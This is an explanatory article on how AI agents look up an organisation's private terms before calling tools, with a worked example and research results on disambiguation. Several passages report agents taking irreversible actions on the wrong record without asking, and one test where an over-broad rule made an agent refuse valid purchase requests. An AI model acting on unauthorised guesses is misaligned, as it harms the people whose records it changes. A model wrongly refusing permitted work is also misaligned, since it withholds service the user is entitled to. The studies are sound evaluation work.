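# How AI agents look up an organisation's own terms before using tools, and what goes wrong

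## From an organisation's words to a tool call

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by operating other programs to do things like search files, query databases and send mail. Companies and public bodies now connect agents to their internal systems, and employees write to them in the shorthand they use with colleagues, much of which has a meaning only inside the organisation. For example, an employee of a software company might ask an agent to "send last quarter's churn figures for Falcon to the platform leads". (Churn is the rate at which customers leave.) The company's database takes a product number rather than the name "Falcon", and its mail system takes a group identifier, so the agent has to find both before it can carry out the request.

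A *mention* is a word or phrase in a request that needs interpreting, and its *referent* is the record, metric, code or person it stands for. *Resolution* is finding the referent, and *mis-resolution* is settling on the wrong one. Agents usually resolve a mention by searching a *knowledge base*, which can be any store of facts about the organisation, from a folder of documents to a graph database. They look for a *mapping*, an entry that links the organisation's term to a record, definition, code or procedure in its systems.

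### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gathered 211 competing definitions of "agent" before he settled on a short one: a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that developers make available to the model, such as a database query or a mail program. They describe each one in a schema, which gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop:

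1. The application sends the model the user's request together with the schemas.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments.
3. The application runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model processes the longer conversation and produces either another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

The model only produces text, and other software acts on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent, in which a user wants a diagram in a project's README file. The model first issues a call to a function named "shell", with the command "cat README.md" as its argument. The software runs the command, which prints the file, and appends the contents to the earlier text. The model's next step starts from that longer text. Whatever an agent looks up therefore goes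 into the same prompt as the user's instructions and influences each later call.

The model also receives only a tool's schema and results, never the code behind it. A schema can specify that a product number is text, but it does not contain Falcon's number.

Some wrong arguments fail immediately, while others are accepted and affect later calls. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (Khan and Farea, 2026) describes an agent that creates purchase orders in a system where the order type must be NB, UB or FO. A model without that list may write a plausible code such as NORMAL, which the test server rejects, giving the agent a chance to correct it. A real supplier number for the wrong supplier would pass the same check. The server would then return an order number, and the agent would use it in its next call without knowing that the order names the wrong supplier.

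### Why training does not supply the vocabulary

A general-purpose model learns mostly from public text, which largely lacks an organisation's code names and in-house metrics. Those terms also change after the model's training ends. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (2025) gives examples of what plant staff type every day, such as "WR" for a work request and "megger the motor", which means testing the motor's insulation with a Megger-brand instrument. Developers can define such terms in the assistant's standing instructions. According to the same paper, though, capturing every term is not feasible, and repeating definitions in each tool's description makes prompts longer and maintenance harder.

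The alternative is to look up terms as they occur. *Privacy Artifact ConnecTor (PACT)* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built at Meta, that calls a search tool when a request contains an unfamiliar acronym or code name. In the paper's example, the agent receives a question about "Project Alpha", searches for the name, finds a snippet describing a cloud analytics product, and continues from there.

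That arrangement depends on the term looking unfamiliar. An acronym like "WR" may well do so, but "offer" has an everyday meaning, and nothing evident would prompt a model to search for another. At the software organisation in *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the word relates to eligibility rules in the ordering service, validity rules in the catalogue and discount rules in billing.

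The best measurement of this effect comes from Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026). They made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, mixing common words given new meanings, invented words, and words that kept their usual meanings. They then asked models multiple-choice questions that depended on these terms, without providing the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of the questions on redefined common words wrong, compared with 25.3% for invented words and 14.8% for words with their usual meanings. GPT-6-astra, a stronger model, got 36.5%, 12.7% and 4.2% wrong. Its error rate was about half that of DeepSeek V4 Flash on invented words, but only about a sixth lower on redefined words.

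The errors were also hard to detect from repeated attempts or stated confidence. In a larger set of questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On redefined words, a wrong answer had lower stated confidence than a right one only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Giving the model the organisation's own definition raised accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own explanation of the term first, accuracy reached only 71%.

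On questions about real commercial contracts, Wu and Xiao found that 157 of 320 initial errors remained after the model received the contract's definition. Models drafted most of the questions and answer keys, and some of those keys were faulty. The tested models could not search or ask for clarification, so an agent with a search tool may do better if something triggers the search.

Besides definitions, agents need other private knowledge, such as which of several records a company relies on. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on questions where they must work this out. For two of the questions, nothing in the data names the right record, and twelve agents together gave one correct answer in 72 runs. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any others and never abstained. They apparently read the record named in the question, found a plausible value and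 stopped.

### Three ways to look something up

*Retrieval* means fetching entries from a knowledge base and placing them in the model's prompt. It has three common forms, each with its own weakness.

Keyword search matches the words themselves. The standard scoring formula, BM25, ranks an entry higher the more often it contains the search words and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Simpler tools such as grep, a command for searching text, only find where a string occurs. Microsoft's *Hybrid search using vectors and full text in Azure AI Search* recommends keyword matching for product codes, specialised jargon, dates and people's names. But a keyword search for "churn" will miss an entry that uses only the term "customer attrition".

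*Vector search* would probably find that entry. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the entries whose lists are closest to the query's. This suits people who, as *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) puts it, describe their needs in everyday language and do not remember the exact term.

Searching by meaning can return passages on the right topic about the wrong company. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) describes a test on 508,714 passages of company filings from the US securities regulator. When Amin asked about supply-chain risks at the drug maker Moderna, the eight closest passages all discussed supply-chain risk, but they came from other companies, including NVIDIA and Entegris. The same question had worked on a single month of filings and failed once the collection grew. Amin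 used a small embedding model and fetched only eight passages. He expects that filtering by the company's identifier would fix the problem, but an agent can only do that if it has already matched the company's name to its identifier.

Many systems run keyword and vector search together and merge the two rankings. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods at finding the source files a software change would touch. Vector search did better mainly on requests that lacked the rare words found in the code, and keyword search caught up when a language model added likely identifiers to the request. But the model may have been trained on those public repositories, and it would be unlikely to produce an organisation's private code name. No method they tried could predict which search would do better on a given request, and merging the two rankings by a fixed rule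 beat either search alone.

For agents, the software around the model also affects how well search works. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared keyword and vector search on 116 questions about long conversation histories. When search results went straight into the prompt, keyword search did better in all ten combinations of model and agent software. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, vector search did better in five of the ten. With keyword search, the same model scored 93.1% in one agent program and 76.7% in another, so a comparison from one product may not hold in another.

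The third form is a query over a *knowledge graph*, which stores things as nodes and their relations as labelled links. The query starts at one node and follows links, for example from a person to the companies she directs and then to their subsidiaries. Khan and Farea point out that vector search cannot find a target that the query does not describe, whereas a graph query can reach it through the nodes linked to it. On questions that require following links, Amin's graph system passed 14 of 15 attempts, while vector search and model-written database queries passed none.

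A graph fails where links are missing. Amin's covered some 200,000 subsidiaries but had only 246 links showing that a listed subsidiary also files its own reports. It was also poor at counting. For the most common place of incorporation, it correctly returned Delaware, but with one company's count of 2,415 instead of the true total of 62,504. These results come from twenty questions and a single model, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

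### The Falcon request, step by step

Suppose the employee writes on 10 November 2026 and the company's fiscal year 2027 began on 1 February 2026. The request contains four mentions, and each has at least one plausible but wrong referent.

| Mention | Intended referent | Plausible wrong referent |
|---|---|---|
| "last quarter" | third fiscal quarter, 1 August to 31 October 2026 | last calendar quarter, 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
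| "churn figures" | `subscription_churn`: subscriptions cancelled in the period, divided by those active at its start | `revenue_churn`: income lost in the period, divided by income at its start |
| "Falcon" | product `PRD-0417`, a billing tool with the code name Falcon | customer `CUS-2093`, Falcon Logistics |
| "the platform leads" | mail group `platform-leads`, nine engineering managers | marketing list `platform-leads-2026`, prospective customers ("leads" in the sales sense) |

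The agent finds the quarter in the finance calendar and the metric in a page of definitions. A keyword search for "Falcon" returns both the product and the customer, because the string is the same. A graph could separate them by following links from the employee to her team and from the team to its products. How an agent should choose between such candidates is a problem of its own. If all four lookups succeed, the agent issues this call:

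```
query_metric({
  "metric": "subscription_churn",
  "filter": {"product_id": "PRD-0417"},
  "start_date": "2026-08-01",
  "end_date": "2026-10-31"
})
```

The database returns 0.042, and the agent puts the figure into a second call:

```
send_email({
  "to_group": "platform-leads",
  "subject": "Falcon churn, Q3 FY2027",
  "body": "Subscription churn, 1 August to 31 October 2026: 4.2%"
})
```

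If the filter is instead `{"customer_id": "CUS-2093"}`, the call is still well formed. The database returns the share of Falcon Logistics's subscriptions that the customer cancelled, which is also a percentage, and the email goes out under the same subject line. This is a *silent error*, meaning the result looks normal and no error message appears. Using the calendar quarter by mistake would be even harder to spot, because it shares two of its three months with the correct quarter.

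### Permissions and the two kinds of harm

A *permission* lets an identity, like an employee's user account, perform an action on a resource, such as reading a file, changing a record or writing to a mail group. A resource's *access list* names the people or groups who hold permissions on it. When a request arrives, the system checks the identity behind it against the list, then carries out the request or refuses it.

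Access lists apply to records, not to words like "Falcon", so *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) argues that a system must match a name to one identifier before it checks access and runs the query. It should also offer the user only the matches she is allowed to see, since even customers' names can be confidential. Suppose all employees may read figures for a product called Falcon, but only the account team may read the records of a customer called Falcon Logistics. An employee asks about the product, and the agent queries the customer's records by mistake. The access check blocks the query if the agent acts under her identity, unless she is on the account team, but may let it through if the agent runs under its own account with wider permissions.

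A bad lookup can cause two kinds of harm. The first is a mis-resolved instruction, as when the agent takes "Falcon" to mean the customer instead of the product and emails the customer's cancellation rate to nine managers as the product's. The second is unintended data access, as when the agent opens the Falcon Logistics contract to find out which Falcon the employee means, although the employee has no right to read it.

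All six false statements Amin recorded in his experiment came from mis-resolution. The model wrote database queries that merged different people with the same surname. False statements became more frequent after he improved the description of the database, because the system then answered questions it had previously declined.

Unintended access is easier to overlook. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) grades actions on the wrong record by risk, with deletion and cancellation at the critical end and reading at the low end. That order makes sense for damage to the records, but it understates the contract case, where reading the wrong record is a breach even if the agent then sends the right figure to the right people.

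## Where the mappings are kept

The Falcon request needed four mappings, which in most companies would be spread across several systems. Finance publishes the calendar, analysts maintain the metric definitions, and the product's code name may appear only in chat. The common kinds of store differ mainly in who writes the entries and in whether the model interprets them or other software applies them.

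### Kinds of store

A *glossary* explains each term in a sentence or so, while a *synonym table* only pairs one name with another, such as "Falcon" with `PRD-0417` or "attrition" with "churn".

*Structured documentation* gives each thing its own page, with labelled fields at the top and free text below. McVeety and Hormati (2026), in *Introducing OKF v0.3*, describe Google's Open Knowledge Format, a specification for writing such pages as plain text files that agents can read. Its only required field is the type of thing the page covers. PPC Land's *Google's OKF wants to be the lingua franca for AI agent knowledge* lists the recommended fields, which include a title, a description, tags and the time of the last meaningful change. A page for the churn metric might look like this:

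```
---
type: Metric
title: Subscription churn
description: Share of active subscriptions that customers cancelled
tags: [churn, retention]
timestamp: 2026-09-14T09:00:00Z
---
Divide subscriptions cancelled in the period by those active
at its start. For lost income, use revenue_churn instead.
```

A *skill file* is also text, but it contains instructions for one kind of task, and an agent reads it only when such a task comes up. The instructions for churn reports might be to take the quarter's dates from the finance calendar, call `query_metric` instead of writing a database query, and name the type of churn in the email.

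A *search index* holds passages copied from documents and chat, usually with an embedding and details such as the date and the access list. People wrote these passages for each other rather than as mappings. For example, an entry could be a chat message from March 2026: "Falcon double-billed three customers overnight, rolling back." An agent can infer from this message that Falcon is a billing tool, but can't get the product number from it.

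A *semantic layer* is a governed set of metric and dimension definitions from which software generates database queries by fixed rules. (A dimension is an attribute for filtering or splitting figures, such as region.) Its entry for churn might be:

```
metric: subscription_churn
formula: cancelled_in_period / active_at_start
dimensions: [product_id, customer_id, region]
default_filter: exclude test accounts
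```

The formula is the same as the one on the documentation page, but here the model only chooses a metric and filters, and the software writes the query. With the documentation page, the model has to write the query from the formula itself and can make a mistake doing so. *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* (2026), from the data platform vendor Snowflake, has a similar entry for net revenue retention, the share of income a company keeps from its existing customers. The entry's default filter leaves out internal and test accounts.

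A *knowledge graph* could hold the two Falcons like this:

```
(Falcon, PRD-0417)           --owned by-->    (Billing team)
(Falcon Logistics, CUS-2093) --managed by-->  (Account team)
```

An *ontology* sets out which kinds of things and relations such a graph may contain, for example that every product has exactly one owning team. Companies use the word more loosely. Snowflake applies it to any machine-readable layer that links concepts and identities across systems. The ontology in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) also covers job roles and the rules for handing work from one role to another. Its entry for a product manager lists the metrics they watch, including churn rate, and the decisions they may approve.

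*Saved memory* consists of notes from earlier sessions, many of them corrections. After an agent emails the wrong figure, it might save the note "For the platform team, Falcon means PRD-0417, not the customer Falcon Logistics." The agent saves such a note only after somebody runs into the problem, so saved memory covers little beyond the questions people have already asked.

These stores overlap. Pages in Google's format can link to one another, and The Decoder's *Google Cloud's Open Knowledge Format turns scattered docs into Markdown files* points out that the links form a knowledge graph. In an internal experiment, Snowflake gave an agent the content of a simple ontology as plain text, including which columns join two tables and what one row of each table stands for. On questions that spanned several datasets, accuracy rose by 20% and the agent made about 39% fewer tool calls. Snowflake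 does not give the number of questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the agent improved without a graph to query, which suggests that some of an ontology's value lies in facts that a text file can hold just as well.

### Four jobs a mapping can do

An entry in any kind of store can serve any of four purposes in a tool call, and the effect of a mistake is different for each purpose.

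| Job | What the entry states | Falcon example | Usual effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | This name is that record | "Falcon" is `PRD-0417` | A correct figure for the wrong record |
| Definition | This metric is computed so | Churn is cancelled subscriptions divided by those active at the start | A wrong figure for the right record |
| Constraint | This field accepts these codes | `metric` accepts `subscription_churn` or `revenue_churn` | A rejected call, or a refusal of a valid request |
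| Routing | For this question use that tool | For churn, call `query_metric` | An answer from an unsuitable source |

When most people talk about looking up a term, they mean identity, or working out which names and records refer to the same thing. OpenAI's *How V7 gives AI agents institutional memory* (2026), an account of a startup that prepares company files for agents, gives a typical question: "How is the same entity named across three systems?" Snowflake answers such a question by linking a customer to its account number in the sales system and to a different number in the support system.

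Routing can happen before or after the model sees its tools. In Snowflake's example, a written procedure for price questions directs the agent to a certified source of prices once it has confirmed the customer segment, contract type and date. Luong Tuan and Sanyal use the ontology to filter the list of more than 600 tools, so that an agent sees only those relevant to its industry. An agent can't ignore this filter as it could a written procedure, because it can't call a hidden tool. But if the filter hides the right tool by mistake, the agent can't know that the tool exists.

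Some entries record both an identity and a constraint. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a case in which the agent did not know how to filter data for a particular product experiment. The filter had to match a specific string in the experiment's gate, the setting in the code that controls who takes part. A saved memory supplied the string, so the agent no longer had to rely on approximate matching. The memory links the experiment to its string, which is the identity, and records that only that exact string will work, which is the constraint.

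These two parts can go out of date separately. If engineers rename the gate, the string is wrong, but the filter still needs an exact match. If they change the filter to accept partial names, the string is still right, but an exact match is no longer required. The four jobs therefore work better as categories for the statements inside an entry than for whole entries, and anyone reviewing an entry like this one has to check both parts.

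### The smallest case: a list of product names

If a mapping only has to record which names refer to the same thing, a single page can be enough. Salesforce's *Agent Script Example* is a tutorial about a skincare company, Aura & Ash, that often renames its products. The company's customer-service agent answers from a PDF of instructions that still uses the old names. It finds the instructions when a customer asks how to use Hand & Cuticle Oil, but replies that it cannot help when the customer asks about Iron Grip Rescue Fuel, the product's new name.

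The remedy is one article in the company's knowledge base that pairs old names with new ones. A small program fetches the article once per session, before the model receives the question, and places the whole list in the prompt. The agent has instructions to check the list when it cannot find a product, then search under the older name. Business staff can edit the article themselves, and nobody has to rewrite the PDF or rebuild its search index.

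Salesforce recommends this method when the documents are mostly accurate but customers use different words for the things they describe. It advises against the method when the list is long enough to affect the agent's performance, or when the documents are easy to update. Developers should also confirm that the agent fails on a new name before they add the list. If the model has already learned a product's nickname from public text, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the list works.

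The list helps only if the first search fails. If Aura & Ash gave a new product another product's old name, the agent would find the old instructions on its first search and have no reason to look further.

### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI built an agent for its own staff to use with the company's data platform. When Xu and colleagues described the agent in January 2026, the platform held 70,000 datasets and served more than 3,500 employees. Many of the tables looked alike. Some included logged-out ChatGPT users and others did not, but the column names didn't show which. Emma Tang, who heads data infrastructure at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that finding the right table was the biggest problem with the agent.

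The agent draws on six sources of context:

1. Table usage covers column names and data types, past queries, and which tables feed into which others.
2. Human annotations are descriptions by experts in each subject, including business meaning and known caveats.
3. Code enrichment comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads the code that produces a table and works out what the table contains, what it leaves out and how often it changes.
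4. Institutional knowledge comes from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, where employees record code names, product launches, incidents and the official definitions of metrics.
5. Memory holds corrections and filters that the agent could not easily work out from the other sources.
6. Runtime context is whatever the agent finds by querying the data warehouse (the company's central database) and related systems while it works.

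Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Every day, an offline pipeline combines the first three sources into a single description of each table. An embedding model then turns each description into one vector, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which draws on an interview with Tang. Codex reads at night, in batches of 100 to 200 tables, and spends five to ten minutes on each. It starts with popular tables, so rarely used ones probably have thinner descriptions.

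When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector. The system searches for the best-matching table descriptions using both vector search and exact text matching. It fetches relevant documents from a separate index that checks the user's access, and adds any relevant memories. The model then writes a query, runs it, inspects the result and tries again if something looks wrong, such as no rows being returned.

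When the store has no description of a table, or only an outdated one, the agent queries the warehouse live to see which columns and values the table contains. But the values alone may not reveal that the table leaves out a group of users. Xu and colleagues concluded that a table's meaning lies in the code that produces it, so they had Codex read that code.

Several of the team's improvements gave the agent less to work with. The team first tried storing all past queries as examples, but most were one-off explorations. ByteByteGo reports that the team therefore now ranks queries by trustworthiness, with those behind popular dashboards at the top. The team also cut the agent's tools from about 40 to 13 because the model confused those with similar functions. Tang told VentureBeat that the model still often settles on a table too confidently, so the team added instructions to compare more candidates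 before starting the analysis.

The agent offers to save a memory for next time when a user corrects it or when it discovers something useful. A memory can be personal, applying only to one user, or global, applying to everyone. Users can also write and edit memories themselves.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of memory with a question about how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator each day over the previous 30 days. The agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without memory, but finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds with it because it could locate the right tables. This single example does not establish how much time memory usually saves, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether the faster answer was correct.

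The team tests the agent's accuracy on a set of important questions for which staff wrote database queries by hand. A grading program compares the agent's queries and results with theirs. But the team has not published the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of the six sources contributes.

Other companies may find the design hard to copy. According to ByteByteGo, code in a single repository produces every table at OpenAI, and each table has notes on its owner and importance. A coding agent would have much less to read at a company whose code is scattered or whose staff build tables by hand. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that the version OpenAI began selling in September 2026 builds no lasting store of context. It combines information from the customer's existing tools for each question, so its answers depend on how well the customer has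 already documented its data.

### One shared memory or one for each agent

OpenAI prepared context for one department at a time but stored it all in one database. Many organisations instead have separate agents for purchasing, finance and support, each with its own instructions and documents. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) argue that this arrangement stops working as the number of agents grows. They work at SAP Signavio, which sells software for managing business processes.

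The argument for a shared store is that agents in the same process need many of the same rules. Suppose a company lets its staff accept an invoice from a preferred supplier if the price differs from the order by less than €250. The agent that checks invoices and the agent that approves payments both need this limit. If the company lowers it to €100 and each agent has its own copy, someone has to find and change every copy. Until that happens, one agent may pass an invoice that the other should stop. With a shared store, the company only has to change the limit once for both agents.

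Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose splitting policies and procedures into entries of one rule each, which they call process atoms. Each atom has a name, a reference to its source document, the situations in which it applies, the required action and the reason for the rule. In one of their examples, every purchase request needs a valid cost centre, the code for the department that pays, and the agent must reject any request that lacks the code.

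Software extracts draft atoms from documents and checks them against existing atoms for duplicates and conflicts. A human expert then accepts, edits or rejects each change. Tags such as "procurement" and "purchase request" help agents find the atoms that apply. Tags were chosen over a formal ontology because an ontology takes a lot of design work before anyone can use it and needs constant upkeep. However, tags can group rules by subsidiary but cannot express a chain of relations, such as which company owns a supplier's parent.

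The idea was tested on a purchasing agent for an invented company with nine policy documents. The agent had to decide whether to create or refuse ten purchase requests, and each setup handled every request four times. With no company documents, the agent acted correctly in 30% of attempts with either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the five passages most similar to the request, it acted correctly in 70% and 80% of attempts, respectively. With process atoms, the rates were 88% and 95%.

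The cost-centre rule explains part of the gap. When an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, the search for similar passages missed the rule, because a finance policy that covers all purchases does not resemble a request for notebooks. With the atoms, most of the remaining errors were refusals of valid requests, which the authors traced to an atom whose scope the extraction software had made too broad.

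This is a small test, and its authors wrote both the documents and the correct answers. They did not test giving the agent all nine documents, arguing that this would not work at the scale of a real company. The test also used only one agent, which is a more basic limitation. A private store with the same atoms would presumably have scored just as well, so the experiment supports splitting documents into single rules but provides little evidence on whether agents should share them.

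The main argument for sharing is therefore that it avoids the work of maintaining copies. But a shared store also takes work, because experts have to review changes and departments have to agree on who owns each rule. Mistakes also spread further. The atom that was too broad, for example, would cause wrong refusals by every agent that retrieved it.

Another difficulty is that teams can use the same term differently. At the company in the Falcon example, engineers use "platform leads" for nine managers, while marketing uses it for prospective customers. Separate stores can each hold one meaning, but a shared store has to record which team uses which meaning, and the agent then has to work out which team the person asking belongs to.

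Separate stores are also quicker to change. The staff at Aura & Ash can add a product name without asking another department, and a mistake affects only their own agent. For one team's shorthand, these advantages probably outweigh the risk of conflicting copies, but they seem small next to that risk for a rule like the €250 limit, which several agents must apply in the same way.

OpenAI's memories can be personal or global. An engineer who saves "Falcon means PRD-0417" as a personal memory affects nobody else. As a global memory, the same note would mislead the account team, for whom Falcon is usually the customer. Xu and colleagues do not mention any review by a second person before a memory becomes global, whereas Kirchdorfer and colleagues would require an expert's approval. That approval takes time, but without it a careless or malicious note could reach every user.

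Organisations can reduce the reviewing by storing less. Luong Tuan and Sanyal compared agents with and without an ontology in 1,800 trials across five industry settings and three models. The ontology helped about twice as much in the two Vietnamese settings as in the English-language ones. They attribute this to the models having learned less about Vietnamese industries in training, and warn that adding information on subjects a model already knows well can make its answers worse. This suggests that reviewers' time is better spent on code names and in-house rules than on general business terms.

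## Choosing one meaning among several

When a search for "Falcon" finds both the product and the customer, the agent has to work out which one the employee means, or recognise that it cannot tell and ask her.

### Six steps from a word to a tool call

In the request for last quarter's churn figures, resolving "Falcon" takes six steps:

1. The agent spots the mention, recognising "Falcon" as a name it has to look up.
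2. It fetches candidates. A search returns the product `PRD-0417` and the customer `CUS-2093`.
3. It ranks the candidates by the request's context. The employee works on the billing team, which owns the product, and the figures are for engineering managers. Both facts favour the product.
4. It chooses a candidate or declines to choose. The product is well ahead here, so the agent picks it.
5. It writes the referent into the tool's arguments, as `"product_id": "PRD-0417"`.
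6. It checks the call. Software can confirm that `PRD-0417` exists, that it is a product and that its code name is Falcon.

For the fourth step, *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* proposes that the agent act only if the best candidate's score exceeds a minimum and leads the second-best by a set margin. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well each candidate fits the mention. Suppose the minimum is 0.8 and the margin is 0.2. If the product scores 0.9 and the customer 0.4, the agent can go ahead. If the request came from a finance analyst who deals with both, the scores might be 0.88 and 0.85, and the agent would have to ask. The minimum matters when the search finds only one candidate and it fits poorly, because there is no second candidate to compare it with.

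Each step can introduce its own kind of error:

| Step | Possible error | Can a later step catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | The agent reads an in-house term in its everyday sense and looks nothing up | Rarely, because there are no candidates to compare |
| Fetching | The right record is missing from the results | Only if the remaining candidates fit poorly or the search reports further matches |
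| Ranking | The wrong record comes first | Yes, if the scores are close enough to prompt a question |
| Choosing | The agent acts on a near tie | Sometimes, if the record's details contradict the request |
| Writing | The argument holds the wrong identifier for the right record | Usually, by comparing the identifier with the chosen record |
| Checking | A wrong call passes | Only if somebody notices the result |

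Errors in the first two steps are the hardest to catch, since the later steps never receive the missing information. A search should therefore return too many candidates rather than too few. Errors in the writing step are easier to catch but easy to make, because the same thing can have a different identifier in each system. *Beyond Document Retrieval* recommends a registry that translates between these identifiers, so the model doesn't have to do it from instructions in the prompt.

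The same paper compares an agent that goes straight from question to query with one that first checks access, resolves names and stops if something is unclear. On 21 questions about synthetic data, the second agent reached the right outcome 95% of the time, compared with 43% for the first. But on the questions that both chose to answer, each was right 90% of the time, so the second agent did better only because it recognised when not to run a query.

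### How errors compound

The Falcon request has four mentions. If the agent resolves each correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so nearly one request in five would contain a mistake. To get 95% of whole requests right, the agent would need to resolve each mention correctly about 98.7% of the time.

The errors may not be independent. An agent that is wrong about the employee's team could misread both "Falcon" and "the platform leads" for that reason. The share of fully correct requests would be 95% if all the errors fell on the same requests, and 80% if no request had more than one error. The 81% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case, and the true figure would be higher if errors tended to occur together.

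### When a question is worth its cost

Asking the employee can prevent a wrong call, but it interrupts her. Let *p* be the chance that the top candidate is right, *L* the cost of a wrong call and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*,

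which is the same as asking when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*.

If reading the wrong figure is 5 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. If paying the wrong supplier is 500 times as bad, the threshold is 1 − 1/500, or 0.998. An agent that is 90% sure what a name refers to should therefore read the figure without asking, but should ask before making a payment. Reading a protected record by mistake could be far worse than reading the wrong ordinary figure, which would raise the threshold.

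Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of this rule in *Value of Information*. They define the value of a question as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, and acts when no question is worth asking. The rule above is the special case in which the answer always reveals the right referent.

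In tests of the method, a language model estimated the probabilities and simulated the user's likely answers. The tasks included a guessing game, where naming the right animal earned 1 point, and a medical version, where the right diagnosis earned 10. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. The alternatives included fixed confidence thresholds, which needed retuning for each combination.

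When a request contains several mentions, it also matters what the question covers. Suppose asking a question counts as a harm of 1 and sending a wrong churn figure as 10, so the agent should ask when its confidence is below 90%. The agent is 95% confident about each of the four mentions, but only 81.5% confident that all four are right. Asking about "Falcon" alone would raise that to 85.7%, which reduces the expected harm by 0.43, less than the harm of asking. A single message that shows all four interpretations for approval could reduce it by up to 1.85, for example "Subscription churn for the Falcon billing tool, August to October, to nine engineering managers. Send?" This assumes that the message takes no more effort to answer than a single question, and that the employee reads it carefully enough to notice a mistake.

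### What agents do when a name fits two records

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, which varied what the search tool returned. The researchers gave agents 16 tasks across 14 fields of work, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations fitted the name equally well. Each agent had tools to search, open records and take an action that it could not undo. Its standing instructions described only its role. The researchers ran each agent 80 times for every version of the search and recorded how often it acted without asking.

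| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count showing two matches | 54% | 0% |
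| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The 36 earlier agents often ignored a count of two, though most could report the number correctly in a separate test. Opening the second reservation took one more search, but most did so in fewer than half of their runs, and they rarely acted after opening it. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, opened it every time but never cancelled anything.

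More reasoning had a similar effect within a single model. gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10% of runs at a low reasoning setting and in over 90% at a high one. At the high setting, it acted on fewer than 5% of the ambiguous requests but still acted on nearly all the clear ones.

But the newest models acted almost every time when the search gave no sign of a second match. Zhao and colleagues prove that no change to the agent can solve this problem. If everything the agent can read is the same whether one record exists or two, it must act equally often in both cases, at least until it asks something. Telling the earlier agents to act only on what the user's words authorised cut their action rate from 54% to 9% when the search showed the count. It also made most of them act much less often when there was only one record, and it did not help them tell one record from two when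 the search returned only the first.

They then tried a similar clash in tau-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. In 87 retail tasks, they added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking. The benchmark's search tool returns only the first match. When the first match was the other customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

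When the search returned both customers, the rate of wrong changes fell from about 12% to about 5%, averaged over both orders of the records. Another version returned no account until the customer gave a street address that matched one. By design, this version could not lead to wrong changes with a simulated customer who knew the address and told the truth. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with it, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the name.

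It is less clear how often deployed tools hide a second match. The researchers had a model review the source code of 418 search tools. Among general-purpose tools that limit the number of results, about two in five did not indicate that more existed. But nearly all of those returned at least ten results, so a clash between two records would still have been visible.

### What happens when agents have to be sure

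*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* tests the opposite approach, in which software blocks a call until the agent has settled on one record. It covers 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" or rescheduling "the launch", with five models and six methods of using tools. The agent never chose the wrong tool in any of the 1,800 runs. With the four methods that required it to act, it used the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs.

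Those errors came from a few kinds of task. When the right calendar event depended on dates or timing, agents that acted directly were wrong every time, typically moving an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch itself. When two people or things had the same name, these agents were wrong 20% of the time. They made no errors with near-duplicate records or similar customer accounts. There were only 60 tasks, so these differences may reflect a handful of badly chosen examples.

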